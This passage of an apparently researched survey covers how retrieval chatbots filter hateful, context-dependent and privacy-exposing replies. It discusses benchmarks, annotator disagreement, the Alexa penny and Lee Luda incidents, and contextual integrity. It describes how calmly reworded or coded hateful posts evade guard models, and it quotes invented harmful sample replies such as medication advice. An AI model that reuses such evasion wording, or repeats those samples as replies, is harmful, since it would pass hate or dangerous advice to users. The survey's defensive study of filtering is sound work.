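| Test | Correct label | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit derogation ("belong in a zoo") | Hateful | 71.4 and 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Swearing that attacks no group | Harmless | 99.0 and 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 and 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 and 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

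SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences mainly because it flagged so little, catching only 9% of all the hateful cases. The other detectors could distinguish hate from swearing but not from condemnation of hate. Perspective scored much higher on implicit derogation (85%) than on *Latent Hatred* (61%), probably because the *HateCheck* sentences are blunt and name their target. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages.

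To build a large dataset, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences and 20 to 50 demeaning ones about each of 13 minority groups. They gave GPT-3 samples of these and had it write similar sentences. It generated 274,186 statements, about half of them meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of the statements contained no slur or swear word. For 14,174 of them, a second program steered GPT-3 towards wording that a toxicity classifier would misjudge.

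*ToxiGen*'s labels are noisy because they record what the researchers prompted GPT-3 to write, not what it wrote. In one check of statements generated without the steering program, people rated only 67.7% of those meant to be toxic as toxic. Training on *ToxiGen* also helped detectors far more with machine-written text than with human posts. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. One detector's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on *ToxiGen*'s own test statements, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on the human posts in *Latent Hatred*.

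### What language models catch now

Large language models are better at detecting hateful posts without slurs than the detectors of 2021, but they still miss calmly worded ones. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 4,745 hateful posts as a reasonable-sounding argument for the same view. A typical argument pairs a principle (groups that increase crime harm the community) with a claim (this group increases crime), and leaves the reader to conclude that the group should go. Two further versions disguise the message more, one by replacing the group's name with a coded reference and the other by turning the argument into a post full of disclaimers and hints.

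The table shows the percentage of posts flagged as hateful. LlamaGuard3-1B is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under fixed categories. The last column shows the percentage of posts from which at least two of three trained raters could infer a hostile view, based on a sample of 500 posts per version.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | LlamaGuard3-1B | Average of 12 systems | Human raters |
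|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 91.6 | 71.2 | 76.8 | – |
| Reasonable-sounding argument | 70.4 | 16.5 | 43.5 | 85.0 |
| Coded group name | 49.4 | 5.2 | 32.9 | 76.0 |
| Disclaimers and hints | 49.8 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 64.0 |

GPT-5-mini missed half of the most veiled posts, but the raters found no hostile view in 36% of them, so detecting 100% is not a sensible target. Su and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so a program that flagged every post would have scored highest. Detection was weakest on politics and social class, where hostility most resembles legitimate debate. GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the strongest current models may do better.

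Su and colleagues also gave some models the unstated step of the argument, for instance that the group harms the community. With this help, Qwen3-4B, a small model, caught 92.4% of the most veiled posts, up from 23.0%. They conclude that the models fail because they don't reconstruct the reasoning. That is plausible, but the added step also makes the accusation explicit, which must account for some of the gain.

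Wang and colleagues sort comments by what a detector needs to judge them. Comments with an obvious meaning go to a small, fast model. If the target is hidden, a large language model first explains the references, and if context is missing, the large model tries to infer it. The method was 69.6% accurate on an English set that is probably *Latent Hatred*, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. On two Chinese sets it reached 74.7% and 91.3%. This spread suggests that the choice of test set affects accuracy at least as much as the method does.

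Explaining the concept of coded language to models helps them interpret coded terms. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes earlier work with a glossary of 300 dog whistles, in which language models decoded terms better when the prompt defined "dog whistle". In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues gave three language models a classification of the ways people disguise meaning. On 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, all three did better with it than with four older classifications or none. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded complaints in Chinese online reviews, which are not hate speech but pose a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of precision and recall, while Gemini-2.5-Flash caught the most codes but raised more false alarms.

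Most of these test sets contain far more hate than a live search would return. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. On average, only 0.29% were hateful, whether openly or implicitly. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision, and detectors did worst in non-European languages. The rarity of hateful tweets alone explains much of the low precision. Among 10,000 such tweets, about 29 would be hateful, and a hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 23 of those along with 199 harmless ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

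### Whose judgement

All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people often disagree about them. All three raters agreed on 45.6% of the tweets in *Latent Hatred* and on 55% of a *ToxiGen* sample. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of *HateCheck* because they found no consensus on when a joke is hateful, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing".

High raw agreement can be misleading when few posts are flagged. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether a post was hate speech. But two people who each flagged a random 5% of posts would agree 90.5% of the time. The annotators' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

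Annotators' backgrounds also affect how they label posts. In the same study, annotators further to the political right were slightly more likely to call a post hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites evidence that amateurs apply the label more often than experts, even after training. It also argues that members of one community can disagree about reclaimed slurs, the insults that some targeted groups now use among themselves, so a builder can't rely on one gay person's view of a word for gay people.

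The usual solution is a majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority and that more than half reported nothing about who the annotators were. Suppose five people rate the joke about women pilots, and the two women find it demeaning while the three men don't. A majority vote labels the joke harmless, and a classifier trained on that label learns the men's view. The survey distinguishes between two purposes. A researcher who wants to describe opinion should keep all five ratings, while an organisation that has to enforce one rule needs a single answer.

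A chatbot either sends a post or doesn't. Even if it adjusted that decision to each user, it would rarely have enough information about a stranger to predict what they find demeaning. Its builders therefore have to choose one standard for everybody, and some users will think it too strict or too loose.

### Declining a doubtful post

Removing a post from a social network silences its author, but a chatbot can skip the post and use another candidate reply while the original stays online. Deciding what to filter is therefore easier for the chatbot's builders, who can reject a post if even one or two raters in five would object.

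Much of the disagreement over labels also matters less for a chatbot, which should repeat neither hateful nor offensive posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of posts marked hateful, offensive or normal, and found that 42.6% of all disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Similarly, Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors' false alarms came mainly from offensive posts that attacked no protected group, and a chatbot does not need those posts.

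They also found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best trained classifiers scored highest. If RubyStar had dropped the highest-scoring 3.2% of its tweets, it would have removed about half of the hateful ones and lost fewer than one of its 26 candidates in an average search. The filter would probably remove a smaller share of implicit hate, which detectors rank less reliably.

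Filtering makes a chatbot's replies only slightly worse on average, but the effect is uneven across topics. Perspective wrongly flagged 46% of the *HateCheck* sentences that said something positive about a group, such as "I love [group]", and most of those that condemned hate. A user would notice nothing when asking about bread, but for a question about Islam or the history of racism, the filter might remove most of the good answers and leave the user with a fallback reply, which is a prewritten safe answer.

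## Posts that become harmful when a chatbot says them

Some posts do no harm where their authors wrote them but cause context-dependent harm when a chatbot repeats them.

Reusing a post as a chatbot reply changes three things. First, the post answers a different message, so "good riddance", written about a broken washing machine, could reach someone whose dog has just died. Second, it loses the surrounding thread, which may have shown that it was a joke or a quotation. Third, the speaker is now a machine talking to one person, who may be a child or in distress. The invented tweet "I'm a nurse, and two more tablets won't hurt you" may be sound advice to a friend whose prescription the nurse knows. When a chatbot says it, the claim to be a nurse is false and the advice could be dangerous, especially to a person alone with a smart speaker, who won't see the objections that other users might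 raise on a forum.

All three changes occurred in December 2021, when a ten-year-old asked Alexa for a challenge. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reports that Alexa quoted a website and suggested touching a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted phone charger. The quoted sentence was accurate, correctly spelled and not rude. Infopackets' *Alexa Tells Child to Play With Power Outlet* explains that the website was warning parents about the craze. The source was a news page, but a social-media post quoted outside its thread can lose its warning in the same way.

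People also struggle to judge words without context. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators labelled speech samples without the conversations they came from. At first they agreed unanimously on only 66% of the samples. They had trouble telling a speaker's own abuse from a passage the speaker was reading aloud, even when the passage came from the Bible.

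### "Kill your foster parents"

The best-known case comes from the 2017 Alexa Prize. *Kill your foster parents* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation, reported that one of the contest's bots had said the words in its title to a customer. The customer called the experience "a whole new level of creepy" in a review on Amazon's website. Amazon investigated and, according to Dastin's unnamed sources, found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context.

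Amazon, which scanned transcripts and shut down offending bots, declined to discuss specific cases with Reuters but called them "quite rare" given the millions of customers involved. They may well have been rare, but the three finalists of the 2018 contest held 1.7 million conversations between August and November, so even one such remark per 100,000 conversations would have meant 17 in four months. A spokesperson also told Vice News that a socialbot could "accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate", as IFLScience reported. But the post may not have been inappropriate on Reddit, where it could have been a dark joke, a line from a film or a tip for a video game.

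Dastin doesn't report what the customer had said or what the Reddit thread was about, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the new setting. A filter that checked only the reply might have caught it, because an instruction to kill members of someone's family is alarming in almost any context. A word list containing "kill" would also have blocked it.

Another case from the same report is harder to filter. A bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which is inoffensive by itself but was vulgar in context. Someone familiar with the incident told Dastin that catching this with machine learning was "almost impossible". That was too pessimistic even then for a filter that checked the whole description, though no filter could have caught it from the word "deeper" alone.

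After Reddit comments made the chatbot Alana nasty, its team at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh switched to cleaner sources and added safeguards to keep it off risky subjects. Dastin reports that Alana still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer. Cleaner sources do not remove context-dependent harm, because an encyclopedia article that is unobjectionable on a screen can be mortifying when a speaker reads it aloud in a family kitchen.

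*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes how Alana chose replies using a ranking program that compared candidates in the context of the conversation and learned from customers' feedback. But such a program learns mainly what customers like, which is a poor guide to rare harm.

### One reply, three messages

A filter that reads only the candidate reply has to treat the same reply the same way every time. In this table, the chatbot answers each invented message with "Yes, do it."

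| User's message | Effect of the reply |
|---|---|
| "Should I ask my boss for Friday off?" | Friendly encouragement |
| "I'm going to send her private photos to the whole class." | Encourages abuse |
| "I can't cope. Should I just stop taking my medication?" | Endangers the user |

Suppose "Yes, do it" is a candidate reply to 1,000 messages and would be harmful after ten of them. If the filter keeps the reply, its recall is zero. If the filter removes it, recall is 100%, but so is the false-positive rate, and precision is 1%. No threshold gives a result in between, because the reply has only one score. More training data wouldn't help, because only the user's message distinguishes the ten harmful cases from the other 990.

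XiaoIce's developers could inspect its stored posts in advance, but they could not check each post as a reply to messages that nobody had written yet. A check on the message and reply together has to run during the conversation. It need not take long, because the chatbot can test its best candidate first and stop as soon as one passes. If one candidate in twenty fails, the chatbot needs about 1.05 checks per reply on average.

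### Does context change people's judgements?

Some research suggests that context rarely changes whether people judge a comment toxic. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of raters. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The groups' majority labels differed for only 13 comments (5.2%).

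Later studies used larger samples and different material. "Context" in this table means the earlier posts that raters saw.

| Study | Material | Context | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | 5.2% changed, mostly to "toxic" |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Previous comment | 5.3% changed |
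| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets still available | "Abusive" fell from 18% to 10% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments found through hate words | Previous comment | 38.3% changed |

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) also compared the share of raters who called each comment toxic with and without the previous comment. Seeing the previous comment lowered that share for 24.3% of comments and raised it for 9.6%. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) likewise found that context mostly made posts seem less abusive. In one example, a user jokes about making an angry phone call, and another replies by playing the person on the other end, swearing and hanging up. Without the first tweet, the reply looks like real aggression.

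In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), raters judged the comment "A brick is more effective" neutral by itself, but hateful once they saw that it answered a suggestion to hit a woman in the face with a chair. Yu and colleagues searched for threads containing hate words and asked raters to label each comment as hate, opposition to hate or neutral. Both choices help explain why context changed so many more labels than in the random samples.

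The 5.2% figure understates the problem even on Wikipedia, because toxic comments were so rare there that a small percentage of all comments can be a large percentage of the toxic ones. Raters without context called 11 comments toxic, raters with context called 16 toxic, and only seven comments were on both lists. A filter that perfectly copied the raters without context would have missed nine of the 16 comments that looked toxic in context. These numbers are tiny, so the true share could be quite different.

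There are also good reasons not to apply the figure to chatbots. In all four studies, raters saw a post with the earlier messages that its author had read and was responding to. A retrieval chatbot puts the post after a message its author never saw, and the studies did not test how often this makes the post harmful. News comments are also long, averaging 56.5 words in the set from Xenos and colleagues, while a short reply such as "same" or "go for it" takes nearly all its meaning from the message before it.

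The raters also answered a narrower question. Pavlopoulos and colleagues defined a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Cheerful encouragement to stop taking medication isn't rude, and it may not make the recipient want to leave.

When a chatbot reuses a post, the user doesn't see the original thread, which may be what led raters to excuse the post. The tweeter who pretended to hang up was joking with someone who understood the joke. A chatbot user who receives only the second tweet sees a stranger swearing at them, which is how the tweet looked to Menini and colleagues' raters without context. Labels based on the original thread could therefore train a filter to allow jokes that the user can't recognise. Raters for a chatbot should see the user's message and the proposed reply, and nothing that the user won't see.

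### Replies that agree with abuse

Agreeing with an offensive comment is one of the most common ways for a harmless phrase to become harmful. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this with ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads. They picked half the threads at random and the other half from threads whose last comment a classifier had scored as offensive. For each thread, five workers marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with those before it.

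Replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time, but with safe comments only 13% of the time. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it, so those who do answer are more likely to agree with it. Half the threads came from forums with a reputation for toxicity, which may have raised the 42% figure, but an automated analysis of five million threads also found that agreement was about three times more likely after offensive comments.

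This is a problem for chatbots that store pairs of posts and replies. When a user types something racist, such a chatbot looks for the most similar stored post, which may well be racist too. The reply stored with it is fairly likely to be "exactly" or "so true". Those words would pass any check on the reply alone, and the matching step has worked as intended.

Chatbots that write their own replies can learn the same habit. Baheti and colleagues added replies from GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT's developers had removed training threads that contained offensive phrases, which reduced the swearing. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of Reddit users' offensive replies. But 179 of its 2,000 replies were still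 offensive, and about 173 of those contained no listed swear word.

Training a chatbot to be polite doesn't stop it from agreeing with offensive comments. In a separate test on 250 offensive threads, two people judged replies from four systems. Blender, a Facebook chatbot trained partly on polite and empathetic conversations, was the least offensive, with 13.6% of its replies judged offensive. But it also agreed the most, in 26.0% of cases, often with openings such as "I know right?" The best alternative, a version of DialoGPT further trained on replies that were inoffensive and neutral towards the previous comment, agreed in 17.2% of cases, compared with 21.2% for the original DialoGPT.

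Detecting agreement automatically is difficult. The best classifier for agreement between neighbouring comments in ToxiChat reached an F1 of only 0.46, partly because people often agree or disagree indirectly.

### Replies that are unsafe only in context

DiaSafety covers other kinds of harm besides agreement with a harmful message. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of 11,492 message-and-reply pairs, mostly from Reddit. Raters first saw each reply alone, and the researchers kept it only if it seemed safe. Raters then judged the reply together with its message for three of the five categories, and a program did so for the other two. A reply such as "I think so" is harmless alone but harmful when it answers a claim that all black people are violent.

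Sun and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the replies alone and another on messages and replies together. The table shows the classifiers' F1 scores, in per cent, for the five kinds of unsafe reply.

| Unsafe reply | Reply alone | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mocks or insults the user indirectly | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Ignores a danger to the user's health, such as talk of suicide | 59.2 | 77.2 |
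| Gives medical advice without qualifications | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Agrees with something toxic | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Expresses prejudice about a group | 48.6 | 66.0 |

Adding the message helped in every category. It helped least with medical advice, which is usually recognisable from its vocabulary. Such advice is unsafe mainly because a general-purpose chatbot is giving it.

Sun and colleagues' classifiers, trained on both safe and unsafe pairs of messages and replies, had an F1 of 84.7% on the unsafe replies. Existing filters did much worse. Perspective, which scores isolated comments, had an F1 of 11.5% when it read only the reply. Labelling pairs at random would have scored 48.1%. When the researchers put the user's message in front of the reply, Perspective's F1 rose to 57.7%. Much of that gain probably came from abuse in the message. A filter that works this way would also block a reply that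 objected to the abuse, such as "that's a horrible thing to say".

That result is encouraging but probably overstates the classifiers' ability. Given only the reply, they still averaged 70.6% across all categories, which is surprisingly high for replies that people had judged harmless by themselves. They must have learned that certain phrases usually appear in this dataset's unsafe pairs. About 45% of DiaSafety's pairs are unsafe, but in ordinary conversation "I agree" nearly always follows something innocent, so relying on such phrases there would cause many false alarms.

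Even with the message, the classifiers wrongly flagged 14.1% of the safe pairs as unsafe. At that rate, RubyStar would still have had about 22 of its 26 tweets on Neil Gorsuch to choose from.

Sun and colleagues recommend two separate checks. The first looks for replies that are abusive in any context, and the second tests the remaining replies against the user's message. They had tried training Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, further on DiaSafety so that it could do both. It reached an F1 of 79.0% on the unsafe pairs, compared with 84.7% for a model without Detoxify's earlier training on isolated comments.

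### Reading the whole conversation

Giving a classifier more text does not guarantee better results. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no consistent gain from several ways of adding the previous comment, probably because their training data contained few comments whose label depended on it. Menini and colleagues trained BERT on two versions of their tweets. Its F1 for abusive tweets was 0.83 when raters and model were both given single tweets, but at most 0.57 when both were given the conversation. The gap remained when both versions had the same number of abusive examples. High scores on isolated posts therefore show mainly that isolated posts are easier to label.

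*Calling the Bluff* (2026) tries to make the link between a message and its context explicit. It introduces BRACE, a detector for harmful dialogue that identifies the topic, looks for indicators of harm, estimates the harm's severity, and then names its type, in that order. BRACE learns from labels at the intermediate stages as well as the last one, and it marks the passages that support its decision. In the invented example of the private photos, the topic and indicators would come from the user's message, and "Yes, do it" would count as encouragement. A moderator could then see why the detector had rejected a reply that looks harmless on its own.

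The relevant message may also be several turns back. A user might mention a plan to hurt someone, chat about football for a while, and then ask, "So should I go tonight?" *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examined a similar problem in programs that illustrate stories, where a user can split a hateful narrative across several innocent-looking requests. It concludes that checking individual prompts or images is not enough, and recommends monitoring the whole session as it happens. Lonely or frightened chatbot users usually aren't hiding their intentions, as the users in that study were, so the signs may be easier to find in ordinary conversation.

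A detector that takes in all the context can wrongly flag harmless messages. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle both text and images, therefore penalizes a model for helping with a goal that earlier turns have shown to be harmful, and also for refusing a clearly harmless question. The same scoring would suit retrieval chatbots, because one that answered every message with a fallback reply could otherwise get a perfect safety score.

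A chatbot could check only the user's message and stop using retrieved posts when that message suggests danger. This would protect the user who mentions stopping medication, whatever posts the search returns. But Baheti and colleagues warn that classifiers often flag harmless messages, and someone who gets a stock answer after describing a bad day may feel brushed off.

Builders can also avoid posts that depend heavily on context. Xenos and colleagues trained a version of BERT to predict, from a post alone, how much its toxicity rating would change once raters saw the previous comment. Its AUC was 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5. They suggest that the wording is often enough to tell that a post depends on context, as with a reply like "NO!!" Unlike a check on the user's message and the reply together, this test can run before anyone talks to the chatbot. The model would need retraining, since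 it predicts changes in the original thread, not a new one. Filtering this way would also remove many replies like "yes", "same here" and "go for it", which help make a chatbot sound like a person.

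## Private material in public posts

Unlike insults or dangerous advice, which hurt the user who receives them, private material hurts people outside the conversation, such as the person who wrote the post or someone mentioned in it. They will probably never learn that a chatbot repeated the material, and the user may notice nothing wrong, so a builder can't rely on complaints or ratings to show how often this happens.

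Personal data is information that identifies a person or can be linked to one. A post may contain a direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number, home address or bank account number. It may also reveal a sensitive fact about its author, such as an illness or a debt, or something about someone else, who may not know the post exists. The posts in this table are invented.

| Post | What it exposes | Who could suffer |
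|---|---|---|
| "Sofa still for sale, ring Dan on 07700 900142." | A direct identifier | Dan, if strangers keep ringing |
| "Six months sober today and nobody at work knows." | A sensitive fact about the author | The author, if a colleague traces the post |
| "My brother is back in rehab and Mum tells people he's on holiday." | Facts about third persons | The brother and the mother |

All three are correctly spelled and contain no swear words.

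A post can identify someone without including a name or number. *Ethical and legal considerations in social media research for health technology assessment* warns that people with rare diseases are at special risk of being identified because only a few patients share the same combination of characteristics. It also mentions parents who write about their children's health. A parent who posts that their daughter is the only child in the county with a certain condition has identified her to local readers.

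### Two replies from RubyStar

RubyStar's tweet thanking Chris for the trip to *Wonder Woman* reveals an almost harmless fact about a third person, and the words "shout out" suggest the author wanted people to see the thanks. But RubyStar's cleaning would have treated "shout out to chris for driving me to the clinic" the same way.

A second reply, in an example from Liu and colleagues, looks more intimate. When a user says they have never been to France, RubyStar thanks them for being an "incredible and inspiring woman", sends "love from France", and adds that it misses them and can't wait until June. The paper uses the exchange to show how a program that works out what pronouns refer to could take "it" to mean June. It doesn't identify the reply's source.

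The reply reads like a message to a loved one. It could also be a fan's message to a singer with a summer tour coming up, in which case repeating it exposes very little. Neither a filter nor a human reader can distinguish the two from the words alone.

### Is a public post free to reuse?

Contextual integrity is the best-known theory that treats some uses of public information as breaches of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that protecting privacy means respecting the norms of the setting in which people share information. She used the theory to explain why watching people in public places can violate their privacy even though anyone there could see them.

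Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a given setting, and norms of distribution cover who may pass it on, and to whom. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who consults other doctors about a patient. The doctor may share the patient's symptoms or family history to help with the diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Nissenbaum (2007) points out that lawyers and doctors already follow such rules as professional confidentiality.

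Applying the theory means identifying the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it is shared. When a chatbot repeats the post about being sober, the subject and type stay the same, but the other three change. The sender is now a machine, and the recipient is a stranger who asked about something else, perhaps giving up alcohol. The terms change because the author could see replies, answer them or block someone on Twitter, but can do none of this when a chatbot repeats the post.

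The opposing view is that a public post is open to reuse because its author chose to publish it. *A content analysis on the perceptions of LGBTQ+ (centred) health care* reproduces tweets word for word, on the grounds that Twitter's users accept terms that let third parties use their posts. The researchers argued that quoting only people who consent would bias the sample, and that paraphrasing would lose the users' choice of words. They hid usernames and conceded that a search might still find the author, but said it would lead only to a public profile.

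The two views often lead to the same conclusion. Both allow a chatbot to reuse a council's tweet that the library will close at noon on Friday, since the council wants people to know. A joke about buses contains no personal data, so privacy is no reason to withhold it, although its author might want credit.

They disagree about the post about the brother in rehab, where the case for open reuse is weak. That case relies on consent, but only the author of the post, not her brother, accepted Twitter's terms. Chris did not consent either, though he has much less to lose.

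The post about being sober is harder to judge. Its author chose a public account. Some people announce such milestones to encourage strangers and would be pleased if a chatbot repeated theirs, while others are thinking only of the small group of friends who usually read their posts. Under contextual integrity, a builder should look at the norms of the setting, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users may have no single norm. Norms also change. If chatbots repeat tweets for long enough, people may come to expect it, and the theory would then give less reason to object.

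Despite these difficulties, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, calls contextual integrity a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. State privacy laws in the United States still mostly rest on "notice and choice", in which a company announces what it will do with people's data and they accept or go elsewhere. The argument from Twitter's terms is similar.

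Recent chatbots have made "it was already public" a less convincing defence. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which reporters from the technology site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Given prompts as simple as a name followed by "address", Grok supplied correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude leak personal data* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation which found that chatbots also retrieve real phone numbers and addresses from old or obscure web pages. A determined stalker might have found those pages unaided, but chatbots make the information easier to find.

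### What users expect

Contextual integrity depends on people's expectations, and surveys by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin found that people expect privacy even for public records and for location data collected in public places. This is evidence that people still care about information once others can get at it.

Most of the evidence on social media concerns researchers who reuse posts. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, a review of studies on health research, quotes a participant who thought that statistical analysis probably needed no permission as long as researchers didn't quote posts. A focus-group member in another study said, "As long as it's de-identified, that's all I really care about." Such interviews show people's reasons but not how many people share them. Even the researchers who copied tweets word for word acknowledged that users often don't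 know they have agreed to reuse, and cited evidence that most Twitter users prefer not to be directly identifiable.

Chatbots are likely to get less sympathy than health researchers. Research offers some public benefit, and a published quotation at least appears as someone else's words, whereas a retrieval chatbot presents the post as its own remark. The chatbot also quotes directly, which is what the first participant made an exception for.

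### Tracing a quotation to its author

RubyStar removed @-mentions from tweets, which hid the usernames of the people addressed. This did little to hide the author, because anyone can paste a distinctive sentence from a tweet into a search engine or Twitter's own search. RubyStar itself found tweets by searching for words in them.

*Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) reviewed medical articles from 2015 and 2016 that analysed the content of tweets. Of these, 72% quoted at least one tweet, and searching for the quoted words led to the person who wrote it 84% of the time. If that rate applies to each article with a quotation, about 60% of all the articles exposed somebody in this way, compared with 21% that printed a username.

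Hiding usernames has since become normal, at least in some fields, but studies still quote posts. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data* examined 108 studies of posts about health care and found usernames or pseudonyms in only four. 52 of the studies quoted posts word for word without paraphrasing any. Only 17 of those 52 described removing names or other identifying details, and even then, people can still search for the remaining words.

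A long, specific chatbot reply may match only one post, which makes it easier to trace to its author than a reply like "Same here", which matches thousands. The short replies that depend most on context are therefore the safest for the people who wrote them, and a builder who filters them out in favour of longer, self-contained posts leaves replies that are easier to trace. Speech offers some protection because a listener has to remember the exact words, while a user of a text chatbot can copy them.

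Other details can also help someone find the original post. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* describes a 1990s dispute over researchers who disguised the names of people on a sexual abuse forum but gave the forum's name and the date and time of the posts. A chatbot that introduces a reply with "someone on a forum for new fathers wrote yesterday" makes a similar mistake, even if it is honest about its source.

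The same article describes how prose style, timing and networks of contacts can identify a person. In one study, researchers took an anonymous map of connections between Twitter users and re-identified a third of those who also had an account on the photo site Flickr, with an error rate of 12%. A single reply reveals far less than a map of someone's contacts, so the risk is greater for a builder who publishes a whole collection of posts.

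### Lee Luda

The best-documented privacy failure by a retrieval chatbot occurred in South Korea and involved private messages rather than public posts. In December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a chatbot that chatted on Facebook Messenger as a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

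Luda's sentences came from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, an app to which people uploaded their KakaoTalk conversations with a partner or a crush to get an estimate of the other person's feelings. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of this and a similar app to train Luda's algorithms. It then put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database from which Luda picked its replies.

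Users soon complained that the chatbot Luda was giving away other people's details. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) lists names, nicknames and home addresses among the exposed details, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) quotes a report that adds bank account numbers. The second paper treats the case as memorisation, in which a model learns passages of its training data so well that it reproduces them. But Luda chose its replies from stored messages, so it could have leaked an address just by selecting a message that contained one.

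Sources disagree about whether Scatter Lab masked the personal details in its data. In the first days of the scandal, Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that the company insisted it had de-identified all its training data. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the company had done nothing to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service’s Violation of the PIPA*, a lawyer's note on the decision, adds that the company had not replaced identifying details in the reply database's messages either.

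Scatter Lab had partly masked a sample of messages that it posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, reports that the company admitted a program had removed real names automatically but missed some. In 1,431 messages there, the regulator found 22 first names and 34 names of city districts or neighbourhoods, along with people's gender and their relationships to each other. Although no surnames appeared with the first names, the regulator still ruled that the sample contained information that someone could use to identify individuals.

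In April 2021 the regulator found eight violations and imposed sanctions totaling 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that this comprised a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won. The total was about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users.

In June 2025, a Seoul court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had disguised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports that the court awarded each affected user 100,000 to 400,000 won and that Scatter Lab appealed.

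The regulator objected mainly to how Scatter Lab obtained consent. The company's privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and it treated logging in as agreement. The regulator decided that users could not have foreseen from that phrase that a chatbot would repeat their messages to strangers. Contextual integrity applies much the same test, although the regulator reached it through data-protection law. Twitter's terms are clearer about reuse by third parties, and a tweet is public from the start, so the ruling doesn't show that repeating tweets is illegal.

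Like the person who wrote the *Wonder Woman* tweet, Science of Love's users shared material that involved another person. Each conversation they uploaded included someone else's messages, so even full consent from the uploader would not have covered the other partner.

### Finding personal data automatically

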